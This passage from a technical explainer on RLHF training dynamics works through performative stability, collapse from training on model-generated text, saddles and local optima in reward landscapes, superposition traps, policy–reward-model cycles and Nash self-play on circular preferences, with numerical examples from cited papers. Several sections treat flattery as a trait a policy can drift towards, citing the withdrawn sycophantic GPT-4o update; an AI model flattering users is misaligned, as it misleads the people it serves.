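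The result assumes that the model's influence grows in proportion to its prediction. Hardt extends it to yes-or-no outcomes, provided that the log-odds respond proportionally to the prediction. In the detail example, the influence levels off once nearly all dissatisfied users have left, which allows two stable points.

A strong enough penalty can still help outside Hardt's assumptions. In the 70/30 version with s = 5, dividing each round's fitted gap by 2.5 leaves one resting point, near 0.33, which has the sign the majority prefers. The penalty keeps the estimate from becoming extreme enough to drive people away. With equal groups, the same division leaves only the resting point at 0, because neither group is a majority.

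Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on text from earlier models. If every round mixes a fixed share of fresh human text with text from the latest model, and each model matches its training data exactly, the error shrinks by that share each round. With no fresh text, the model doesn't change, so every model is performatively stable, however bad it is.

Keeping old data slows this process. If developers add 10% human text and 90% generated text to a growing pool each round, the error falls roughly as t^(−0.1) after t rounds. It takes on the order of ten billion rounds to fall to a tenth, compared with 22 when each model trains only on the latest mixture. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling helped, but their pool held old answers with correct judgements attached. In a pool of generated text, the old models' mistakes remain, and later models train on them as if they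 were correct.

### Policies that change their environment

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because a policy affects both its rewards and the situations it faces later. For example, a chatbot's answer affects the user's next question. In performative reinforcement learning, a policy is stable if it is the best policy for the environment that its deployment creates.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixing policies doesn't solve the existence problem in reinforcement learning, although it does in prediction. A mixture is locally stable if no small adjustment to its policies would raise the average reward in the environments they create. It is globally stable if no other policy, however different, would do better in those environments. An online algorithm can always reach local stability, however the environment responds,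 but there may be no globally stable mixture.

Mandal's counterexample is a chain of steps, each with two possible actions. In environment A the first action is safe at every step, and in environment B the second is. The deployed policy always faces the environment in which it does worse. In a simple case, the chain has two steps, the unsafe action always fails, and the mixture consists of two policies that choose almost at random. One slightly favors the first action, so deploying it produces environment B. The other slightly favors the second, so deploying it produces environment A.

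Each policy completes both steps about 25% of the time. Shifting slightly towards either action gains in one environment what it loses in the other, so the mixture is locally stable. But it is not globally stable, because a policy that always took the first action would succeed every time in A and never in B, for an average of 50%. Deploying that consistent policy wouldn't help, though, since the environment would respond with B.

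Mandal proves that an online algorithm gets close to global stability if the policy can change the environment's transitions only within a narrow range. The remaining gap is proportional to the size of that range, and some gap of this kind is unavoidable when the learner observes only the results of its own actions. For RLHF, this means that a training method based on small improvements can settle on a policy even though a very different one would do better with the same users.

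A stable policy may also be far from optimal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier proof that the distance between stable and optimal policies can stay above a positive constant. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies and measures the total change in reward, so its gradient estimate includes the environment's response. It reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if a term that favours randomness is strong enough relative to that response.

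Like the correction by Gauthier and colleagues, this algorithm restores an effect that ordinary training ignores, so it carries the same risk when a policy can change what people reward.

### How long a run would have to be

None of the RLHF runs described here is long enough to establish that a policy has reached an equilibrium. Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds, and the small gains in the last round are equally consistent with a policy near equilibrium and one still improving slowly. Their gold model also had fixed preferences and labeled every comparison, so their experiment couldn't have produced the lock-in that occurs when users leave.

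The language-model run by Gauthier and colleagues used 500 prompts and updated the weights once every four steps, for a total of 125 updates. They compared the policies only after training, so their results don't show whether the policies were still changing. Their simulated task ran for 4,000 rounds and leveled off, but the policy's step size fell from 0.05 to 0.001 during the run. By their schedule, it was already below a tenth of its initial value at the halfway point. The shrinking steps alone could have flattened the curve. The run with the larger reward model came close to the ideal in the same number of rounds, so the small reward model probably caused the shortfall, but this doesn't prove that the policy had reached a stable point.

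Evidence of an equilibrium would require many further rounds at a constant step size, with new reward models that keep returning to the same scores after a disturbance. Even a very simple system could need many rounds. In the detail example with s = 2.5, an estimate that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.018 after four complete refits, and it takes about 35 refits to come within 5% of its resting point of 0.62.

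## What changes when the reward landscape is not convex?

The original plain-or-flattering learner always succeeds because its loss has a single valley. Neural networks lack that guarantee, even with plentiful, unbiased votes, because their outputs are not linear in their weights. In RLHF, a learner could get stuck in either of two landscapes: the reward model's training loss as a function of its weights, or the expected reward as a function of the policy's weights.

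### Fitting the reward model

The smallest "network" has two weights in series, so the estimated gap is θ = u × v. Any pair of weights with a product of 1 gives the correct gap, but the slope of the loss is also zero at u = v = 0. From there, the loss falls if both weights rise together and rises if one goes up and the other down. This point is a saddle, like a mountain pass. A saddle is strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

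With step size a, each vote makes these changes:

- u changes by a × (Y − σ(uv)) × v.
- v changes by a × (Y − σ(uv)) × u.

At the saddle, neither u nor v changes, whichever way the person votes. A learner that starts at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5 keeps u = −v forever, so its estimate can never become positive. A random start almost surely avoids this, but the saddle can still slow the learner down. From u = v = 0.01 with a step size of 0.01, the average path takes about 1,750 votes to reach an estimate of 0.25, compared with about 125 for a learner that adjusts θ directly from 0.

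When the data are fixed, the training loss of a very wide network may have no bad local minima. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such a guarantee for smooth networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. In online learning, however, the data keep changing.

### A policy stuck below the best reward

A policy can get stuck even when the reward model is exactly right. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, construct a policy with one adjustable angle θ. In the plain-or-flattering setting, it would give the plain answer with probability

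p(θ) = 1/2 + (cos θ + ½ cos 2θ) / 6.

If plain is better by 1, training moves the angle in whichever direction makes plain answers more common:

```
θ (degrees)    0      60     120    180    240    300    360
plain         75%    54%     38%    42%    38%    54%    75%
               ●--<---<------○-->---●---<--○------>--->--●
```

At 180° the policy gives the plain answer 42% of the time, and any small change of angle lowers that share. This is a local optimum of the reward. Training that starts between 120° and 240°, a third of all angles, settles there. The local optimum remains at every strength of KL penalty towards a policy that gives both answers equally often. The points at 120° and 240° are unstable. If the policy had a second parameter and these points maximized the reward along it, they would be saddle points.

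A plateau is a stretch where the slope is tiny but not zero. Expected reward under the ordinary policy p = σ(θ) has one at each end. Its slope is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, and at θ = −8, p(1 − p) is about 0.0003.

Plateaus alone don't prevent convergence. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses a policy with a separate adjustable score for every answer, trained repeatedly on its own outputs weighted by their rewards. With unlimited samples and a small enough learning rate, training reaches the best policy from any finite start. The trap at 180° comes from how the angle determines the probabilities. Language models also lack a separate score for each answer, since all their answers depend on the same weights.

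### Noise dislodges a learner from saddles, not from valleys

*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle when the step size shrinks as n^(−ρ) with 0 < ρ ≤ 1. This extends Pemantle's earlier theorem, which covered isolated saddles, to connected ridges of saddles, which are common in networks with more weights than they need.

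Like the earlier results on unstable points, the theorem requires the noise to be bounded and to push in every direction. The noise in the u × v example doesn't push in every direction. The theorem also excludes landscapes that flatten out at large parameter values, as the expected reward of the policy p = σ(θ) does.

A local minimum is an attractor if the loss curves upwards in every direction there. A learner that starts nearby and takes small, shrinking steps will very probably stay near the minimum, even if it is a bad one. If the step size is constant, the learner eventually leaves, but only after an exponentially long time.

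Mertikopoulos and colleagues warn that shrinking the step size quickly can trap a learner in an inferior minimum. They suggest keeping it constant for most of a run and shrinking it only at the end.

### Proofs of global convergence

Some papers nevertheless prove that online RLHF with neural networks finds the global optimum. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, present theirs as the first. Their algorithm takes into account that a change in the reward model changes the policy, and with it the data. The proof rests on these main assumptions:

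| Assumption | What it rules out | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The slope of the reward-fitting objective is at least proportional to the shortfall from its best value | Local optima, saddles and plateaus in reward fitting | Low: it assumes away the main difficulty |
| The same holds for the policy's reward plus a small multiple of the reward-fitting objective | The same obstacles for the policy | Low |
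| Every small change in the policy's weights changes its behaviour | Redundant weights | Low for large networks, better if only the last layer is trained |
| The distance to the best policy weights is at most proportional to the lost reward | Several equally good settings, and rounded peaks | Very low |
| The networks can represent the required functions up to a small error | Networks that are too simple | Reasonable for wide networks |

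The assumption about distance fails near any smooth peak inside the permitted range, because the lost reward there is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the peak. Moving ten times closer cuts the loss about a hundredfold, so no fixed proportion between loss and distance can hold.

The assumptions about slopes can't hold over an unlimited range of weights either. The 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues proves this for a stronger version, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, in which the squared slope is at least proportional to the shortfall. If the weights start anywhere except at the optimum and keep moving in the direction that worsens the objective, the condition forces the shortfall to grow exponentially, which is impossible if the objective is bounded. The weaker version in the 2024 proof also forces unlimited growth, but the reward-fitting objective in that proof is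 bounded because it is an average probability.

Even the global optimum of that objective differs from the true gap. The objective averages the probability that the reward model assigns to people's actual choices, without taking logarithms. If 73.1% of people choose plain and the model predicts plain with probability q, the average is 0.731q + 0.269(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the optimum exaggerates the gap as much as the reward limits allow.

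The final error bound also contains the term m^(−1/6) × D^7, for networks with D layers of m units. Ignoring constants, a two-layer network would need more than four trillion units per layer to bring this term below 1.

*On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the amount of data required, but according to the 2026 paper it relies on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for the policy. The 2026 paper replaces that condition with a strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy in a small region around the reference policy where the landscape has a single optimum. For the reward model, it guarantees only that the slope becomes small, which can also happen at a saddle or a bad local minimum.

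*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a global result for policies whose scores are linear in fixed features, which corresponds to training only a network's last layer. Without an extra penalty, the reward landscape is guaranteed to have a single peak only while β times the distance from the starting weights stays below 0.174. With β = 0.25, an answer that starts at 50% against one rival could rise to at most 80% within that region. Adding a penalty for leaving a reference policy extends the guarantee to the whole permitted range of weights. But the penalty also pulls the optimum towards the reference policy, so the learner finds the best solution to the penalized problem, not the original one.

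### When a perfect fit supports the worse policy

In the proofs above, the fitting itself can go wrong. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can also get stuck when every fit is globally optimal. In superposition, a representation stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does harm only when two overlapping features occur together, and the policy influences which features occur together.

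In the main example, an agent chooses between two actions, S and E. Two of three features then become active, and the agent must report both values from a two-dimensional code, which gives each feature a direction in a plane. The agent can read both values exactly if their directions are perpendicular, but any overlap mixes the values together. The overlap between features 1 and 2, written g₁₂, ranges from 0 when their directions are perpendicular to 1 when they lie on the same line, and g₁₃ and g₂₃ are the overlaps for the other pairs.

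Action S activates features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, with equal probability. Action E activates 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. Without other noise, the average errors are

error after S = g₁₃ + g₂₃, and error after E = g₁₂ + g₁₃.

The agent earns a base reward minus the error, and the base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E. If it chooses E with probability p, the code that best fits its data minimises

p × g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) × g₂₃.

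An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together. Its best code puts them on the same line, perpendicular to feature 3, and fits its data without error. With that code, E would earn 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so avoiding E is the right choice. But if the agent switched to E and refitted its code, features 2 and 3 would share a line instead, and the agent would earn 0.5 with the same two dimensions.

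| Share of E in the data | Main overlap | S earns | E earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.382 | 1 with 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, equally | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.618 or more | 2 with 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

When E's share is between 0.382 and 0.618, the best code changes smoothly, and the two actions give the same reward at a share of about 0.436. If the policy moves towards the action with the higher reward and the code always fits the current data perfectly, the policy ends up choosing only S from any starting share below 0.436 and only E from any starting share above it. An agent that starts at 0.3 gets an average reward of −0.15 at first and 0 at the end, so its average reward rises throughout even though it settles on the worse policy.

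Continued exploration doesn't necessarily help. If a rule forced the agent to choose E at least 30% of the time, the best code would still put features 1 and 2 on the same line, and the policy would stay at 30%. Unlike the learner that abandoned plain answers after a few bad votes, this agent has plenty of data about E, but the fit gives that data too little weight.

Separately training the part that reads the code narrows the trap but does not remove it. If the code contains noise of variance η, the trap persists for any base advantage of E below 1/(1 + η)². At η = 0.1 that limit is 0.83, well above 0.5. A third dimension would remove the trap, because all three directions could then be perpendicular.

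### The replay condition

Replaying stored observations can keep E's weight in the fit high even when the policy avoids E. Suppose that a share α of the fitting weight goes to stored data, of which a fraction ν comes from the best action. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best action, provided it starts with some chance of choosing it, if

α × ν > (ε_J + ε) / (Δ − ζ).

Here Δ is the best action's lead when each action has a code fitted to it alone. The error in comparing returns is at most ζ, which must be smaller than Δ, and ε is the fitting error. The unavoidable conflict between actions is measured by ε_J, the smallest that the worst extra error can be when all actions share one code.

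In the three-feature example, Δ is 0.5 and ε_J is 0.4375. With exact fits and returns, the condition requires at least 87.5% of the weight to be on E. This is far more than necessary, since E earns more than S once its weight exceeds 43.6%.

Replay reduces the agent's final reward if it continues forever. If 90% of the weight goes to stored data split equally between the actions, E's weight never falls below 0.45, and the policy converges to E. But the final code still gives S 45% of the weight, so the agent earns about 0.24 instead of 0.5.

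### Experiments with neural networks

Shi and colleagues first isolated the effect of which features occur together. They fitted codes to two datasets in which each of four features appeared equally often with the same values, but 40% of the observations came from E in one dataset and 60% in the other. The two codes fit equally well, but E earned 0.496 less than S with one and 1.496 more with the other.

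Neural networks were then trained with PPO on the three-feature task, using only rewards. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, 4 of the 100 runs that started with a low probability of E ended up preferring it, compared with all 100 that started with a high probability. The runs that started with a high probability earned 0.131 more reward on average. With 64 dimensions, every run ended up preferring E, regardless of its starting probability.

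In a four-stage version of the task, agents normally had to master each stage before they could practise the next. The remedy tested was to let them start at any stage for a while. This improved the final return in all 20 paired runs with the narrow bottleneck, and in all 20 when the encoder was frozen. Better access to neglected situations therefore helped the rest of the network too, so the improvement isn't evidence that the representation alone caused the problem.

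The results were less uniform on standard control tasks. Replay balanced across the phases of a task raised the average return of one algorithm, TD-MPC2, from 749 to 863 on one task and from 177 to 206 on another. The return of another algorithm, SAC, fell from 40 to 29 on the second task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their gains on public tasks don't show that superposition is the cause. The reversal did not appear at every scale in further tests with 16 to 64 features.

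All these agents receive known returns, not human feedback, but a similar trap is conceivable in preference learning. Suppose an assistant's limited capacity has gone to brief answers, so its detailed ones are clumsy. People would honestly vote for the brief answers, and the reward model could score every answer correctly. But developers couldn't tell from these votes that people would prefer detailed answers from a model trained to write them well. To find out, they would have to train that model separately before asking for comparisons. Whether large language models have little enough capacity for this to happen is an open question.

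### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A policy can also stall when its reward model ranks answers correctly but scores them almost equally. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In the plain-or-flattering example, a reward model that shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.01 still ranks every pair correctly, but the slope of the expected reward is a hundred times smaller. With a KL weight of 0.25, the optimum also moves from 98% plain answers to 51%.

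Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, which measures how much the rewards of the policy's own answers to a prompt differ. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

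Multiplying all rewards by 100 would fix the two-answer example, but it would help little if the reward model clearly separates only answers the policy almost never gives. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and leave another on a plateau. Razin and colleagues also prove, for policies with a separate score for every answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model succeeds if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others.

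To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with several reward models on a common scale. Another reward model, ArmoRM, represented people's true preferences. One of the reward models used for training kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores, which gave it a variance of 0.11. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

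The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation than either alone, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of models, one of which was built to have low variance.

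During the first two passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, as the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't make up for inaccuracy. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy tested, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

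## When does learning go round in cycles instead of settling?

When a policy and a reward model keep adjusting to each other, they can circle the right values without settling on them, unlike a policy on a plateau or in a poor local minimum, which stays where it is.

### Why one objective can't loop and two can

A learner that climbs a single objective in small steps can't go round in cycles. The objective rises wherever its slope isn't zero, so the learner can't return to a point it has left, where the objective was lower.

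Two learners with different objectives need not have any quantity that always rises. Let x be the policy's excess of some trait, such as flattery, over what people want, and let y be the correction that the reward model has learned. Suppose that on average

- dx/dt = 0.5x − 2y − x³
- dy/dt = ε × (x − y).

The excess x makes itself grow (0.5x), the correction y pushes it down (−2y), and the cubic term stops it from growing without limit. The correction moves towards the current excess at rate ε. The excess would settle at 0.71 or −0.71 if there were no correction, and would go to zero if the correction always equalled it.

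The only resting point is x = y = 0. Near it, the cubic term is negligible and the rates of change form the matrix

```
 0.5   -2
 ε     -ε
```

A resting point of two such equations is stable if the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace is 0.5 − ε and the determinant is 1.5ε, so zero is stable when ε is above 0.5. Below 0.5, paths near zero spiral or run away from it, but the cubic term keeps them bounded. As there is nowhere else to rest, they must approach a limit cycle, by the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem. Approximate solutions give these cycles:

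| Speed of the correction (ε) | Largest excess | Length of one lap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 15 |

The correction overshoots because the reward model learns it too slowly. The correction is still small while the excess builds up and still large after the excess has gone, so it pushes the policy into a shortage. Just above the threshold, the swings die out slowly. At ε = 0.6, each swing is still about 72% as large as the one a full cycle earlier, so a short run could easily look like a lasting cycle.

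Many developers refit the reward model completely between rounds. Even an accurate refit can do harm if the policy then trains against it for too long. Suppose y jumps to the current x at the start of each round and then stays fixed. After a round of length T, a small excess x becomes (4 − 3e^(T/2)) × x. Rounds shorter than about 1.02 shrink the excess, while longer ones reverse its sign and enlarge it. With very long rounds, x alternates between 1.58 and −1.58, more than twice the excess the policy would reach with no correction.

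### Smaller steps slow a cycle but don't remove it

In the example, ε is the reward model's step size divided by the policy's. If both step sizes shrink in proportion, ε stays the same, and the noisy updates follow the same equations more and more closely. The cycle remains, but each lap takes more updates. At ε = 0.25 and a constant policy step of 0.01, a lap takes 960 updates. If the policy's step at update n is 1/n instead, a lap that starts at update 100 ends at around update 1.5 million, and the next would end at around update 20 billion, so a chart of the run would look like convergence. Shrinking the policy's steps faster than the reward model's removes the cycle, because ε then rises past 0.5.

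Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher studied such cycles in min-max problems, where one learner chooses x to minimise a function Φ(x, y) and another chooses y to maximise it. The best-known case is generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Hsieh and colleagues show that many training methods for such problems fit the update scheme described earlier, so the same theorems on chain-transitive sets, attractors and unstable sets apply to all these methods.

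The simplest min-max problem is Φ = xy. Its differential equation moves the pair (x, y) in circles around the origin. With a constant step size of 0.1 and no noise, each ordinary update increases the distance from the origin by about 0.5%, so the pair spirals outwards. The extragradient method first takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then applies those slopes from the original position. This reduces the distance by about 0.5% per update, so the pair spirals inwards.

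A tiny change to the problem defeats both methods. Hsieh and colleagues add c × (y²/2 − y⁴/4), with c = 0.01 in their illustration, which gives

- dx/dt = −y
- dy/dt = x + c × (y − y³).

The new term pushes the pair outwards when y is small and inwards when y is large. Averaged over a circle of radius r, the two effects balance at r² = 4/3, and the learners reliably approach a cycle near that circle. The only point where both slopes are zero is the origin, which is unstable. The cycle is a spurious attractor because no point on it solves the problem.

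Extragradient can't escape the cycle with shrinking steps. Near the origin, a step of size a produces an inward pull of about a²/2 per update, while the new term produces an outward push of about a × c/2. A constant step of 0.1 would keep a pair that starts near the origin there, but once the step falls below 0.01, the push is stronger than the pull.

In another example from Hsieh and colleagues, the correct solution is stable but two cycles surround it. The inner cycle is unstable and repels learners that approach from outside, so they are very unlikely to reach the solution. Averaging all past positions made some runs stop at points that weren't solutions. Adam and several methods that use second derivatives also failed on these problems. All the examples have only two parameters, though, and Hsieh and colleagues call it an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

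### When preferences themselves are circular

People's combined preferences can form a cycle even if everyone votes sincerely. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fit to evenly sampled pairs gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference in each pair where the true figure is 67%.

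Some developers therefore drop the reward model and train the policy to win comparisons against its own current version. Suppose each round trains a new policy until it beats the old one as often as possible. A policy that always gives A is then replaced by one that always gives C, then by one that always gives B, and then by one that always gives A again. Each new version wins 67% of comparisons with the previous one, but after three rounds the policy is the same as it was at the start.

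Gentler training gives a smoother loop. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(step size × win rate against the current policy) and rescales. For very small steps, the shares then follow

- rate of change of A's share = (A's share) × (B's share − C's share) / 6,

and likewise for B and C. The product of the three shares never changes, so the policy moves on a closed loop. From 50% A and 25% each for B and C, every answer's share swings between 19% and 50% for ever. With larger constant steps, the product falls at every update, and the policy spends longer and longer stretches giving almost nothing but one answer.

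The usual target in such cases is a Nash policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy:

Nash policy = the π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

In this cycle, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that answer. In the earlier example with plain, mild and flattering answers, it would give the plain one, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit ranked mild first. But a Nash policy doesn't resolve the disagreement in the cycle, because whichever of A, B and C it gives, two-thirds of users would have preferred one particular alternative.

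Training usually adds a KL penalty for each side, as in the game that *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies to diffusion models. At the new equilibrium, each answer's probability is proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(win rate against the equilibrium policy / β).

The penalty damps the rotation, so plain self-play also settles if its steps are small enough. But the penalty also moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, a penalty weight of β = 0.25 puts the equilibrium at about 57% A, 17% B and 26% C. A policy that always gave C would win 57% of comparisons against that mix. A weight of 0.01 brings the shares to about 33%, 31% and 36%, but damps the rotation much more slowly.

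### Averages and final policies

Each answer's average share over a full lap of the undamped loop is exactly a third. The average policy from plain self-play is therefore the Nash policy, even though no single version is close to it. To use that average, a company would have to store every past version of a language model and pick one at random for each request. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the target.

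Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, achieve this with the trial-step idea. Each answer has a score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^score. With step size η, an update has two stages:

1. trial score = (1 − ηβ) × score + ηβ × reference score + η × win rate against the current policy
2. new score = (1 − ηβ) × score + ηβ × reference score + η × win rate against the trial policy.

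If A is common and the other two are equally rare, the trial policy already contains more C, which beats A, so the real update gives A less weight than plain self-play would.

With exact win rates, the bound on the KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. The proof requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2m + 1), where m is the number of possible answers. With three answers and β = 0.25, the bound halves about every 20 updates. With three answers and β = 0.01, halving takes nearly 500 updates. With a million answers and β = 0.25, it takes over 5 million. A language model has far more possible answers than that, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how fast one trains. Noise in the win rates doesn't change the bound on the speed, but it adds a constant error that further updates don't remove.

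To compare methods without the penalty, researchers use the duality gap. It is twice the margin above 50% that the best rival can achieve, so a rival that wins 55% of the time means a gap of 0.1. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, list how many updates each method needs to reach a gap of δ, apart from logarithmic factors and constants:

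| Method | Updates needed | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent (plain self-play) | 1/δ² | average policy |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 1/δ² | final policy |
| Extragradient preference optimisation | 1/δ | final policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ) | final policy |

The last method adjusts the policy using a prediction based on recent updates and needs no KL penalty. When it started near "always A" on circular preferences like those above, it first oscillated and then converged, with the remaining gap shrinking by a nearly constant percentage with each update. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens for any preferences that have a Nash policy giving every answer some probability.

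That assumption is demanding. An answer can have positive probability in a Nash policy only if it wins exactly half of its comparisons with that policy, so for a language model, the assumption would require even gibberish to win half the time. The bound on the initial period also contains a factor of 1/p⁶, where p is the probability of the rarest answer in the Nash policy. For p = 1%, that factor is a trillion. Chen and colleagues also cite a result that final policies can converge arbitrarily slowly under many such methods, even with two actions.

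Real feedback is also less informative than a table of exact win rates. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies players who see only the results of the actions they take. At the rate in its title, halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that standard self-play can become exponentially less efficient as 1/β grows, because the policy's own updates may not explore enough. Their version explores deliberately and avoids this exponential dependence.

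### What the language-model experiment shows

Zhou and colleagues tested their extragradient method on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on public comparisons, supplied the "true" preferences. They trained with each method for ten passes through the data and compared the two best checkpoints from each. The extragradient policies beat the reference policy in about 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for plain self-play and a method called Nash-MD. Against policies from the closest competitor, magnetic preference optimisation, they won 51% to 53% of comparisons.

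Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences as non-transitive because magnetic preference optimisation did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head. That pattern contradicts a Bradley-Terry model, but it isn't a cycle, since both methods beat the reference. Their results put all six methods and the reference policy in a single order, in which each beats everything below it, so the experiment doesn't show that circular preferences affected training. It also doesn't test last-iterate convergence, because choosing the best checkpoints would hide any oscillation. The extragradient method's best checkpoints came from the fifth and eighth passes, not the last.

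### Learners whose own model keeps them moving

A single learner can also cycle forever if its model is wrong. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives an early example, in which a seller with a wrong model of demand never settles on a price. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) works through a numerical version in which the seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The values that fit average sales at both prices, α = 42 and β = 4, lie outside those ranges.

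After charging only 2, the seller settles on α = 40 and β = 3. These values predict sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller switches. Once the seller has charged only 10, every best-fitting model predicts revenue of 20 at the high price and at least 53 at the low one, so the seller switches back. The price keeps changing, but the high price's share of past choices approaches 1/36. When the share is below 1/36, the seller's best-fitting model predicts more revenue at the high price, and when it is above, the model predicts more at the low price.

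With three actions, even the frequencies of the actions may not settle. In an example by Esponda and colleagues, each action shifts the average outcome towards its own corner of a triangle, but the agent believes that its actions have no effect. After choosing mostly action 1, the agent prefers action 2, then action 3, then action 1 again. Equal frequencies are an equilibrium, but any new choice disturbs them and the disturbance grows. The frequencies almost surely follow a limit cycle. Choice number t changes them by only about 1/t, so each lap eventually takes longer than the previous one by a constant factor.

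### Chaos from steps that are too large

The argument that learning with a single objective cannot cycle assumes small steps. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives an example where step size matters. Several learners predict the same outcome, and their predictions push it the opposite way, as a forecast of heavy traffic might send drivers elsewhere. In the differential equation for this system, a certain quantity always falls, so solutions converge to a single stable point. Under mild conditions, the learners also converge there if their steps are small enough.

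In their simulation, one number p between 0 and 1 describes the model, and the stable point is p = 0.7. Each update changes the log-odds of p by

−20 × (step size) × (1 + L) × (p − 0.7),

where L is the learners' total influence on the outcome. The point 0.7 is stable only if (step size) × (1 + L) is below about 0.48. With L = 14 and a step size of 0.05, the product is 0.75. From a start at 0.20, p then goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles.

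Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, large enough influence makes this kind of system chaotic. There is then an uncountable set of starting values from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Because influence adds up across learners, the group could be unstable even if each learner is cautious. In simulations, the chaos persisted when the learners estimated their updates from 100 noisy samples.

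Several companies tuning chatbots on the same users could in principle face this problem, but only if people reacted against what the systems favoured. When people grow used to what they see, as in the earlier example with two stable points, the feedback instead reinforces what the systems favour.

### The evidence from RLHF

No published RLHF run seems to show a clear limit cycle. The best version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment did not swing back and forth, although its four rounds would be too few to reveal a slow cycle. Gauthier and colleagues' simulations did not swing back and forth either.

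Developers could also be part of a slow feedback loop. Users complain about flattery, the company changes the reward, and the next model may be too blunt. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but one correction isn't a cycle. In the equations above, corrections made this way would have a small ε, which is the condition for overshooting.

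## How can a wrong equilibrium be detected and left?

A cycle shows up on a long enough chart, but a wrong equilibrium looks like success because the learner's predictions are accurate. In the earlier example, people's votes lean towards whatever the system favours. At the wrong fixed point, −1.86, 87% of people choose flattery, exactly as the learner predicts. Always predicting the more likely choice is then right 87% of the time, whereas a perfect model of uninfluenced people would predict their choices correctly only 73% of the time. The average prediction loss is also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.58.

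User surveys can miss the problem too. In the example where dissatisfied users leave, 98% of the comparisons made when the learner is at the wrong estimate come from the group that estimate suits. A learner that has stopped showing plain answers also gets no votes on them that could contradict its estimate.

### Restarts and displacement

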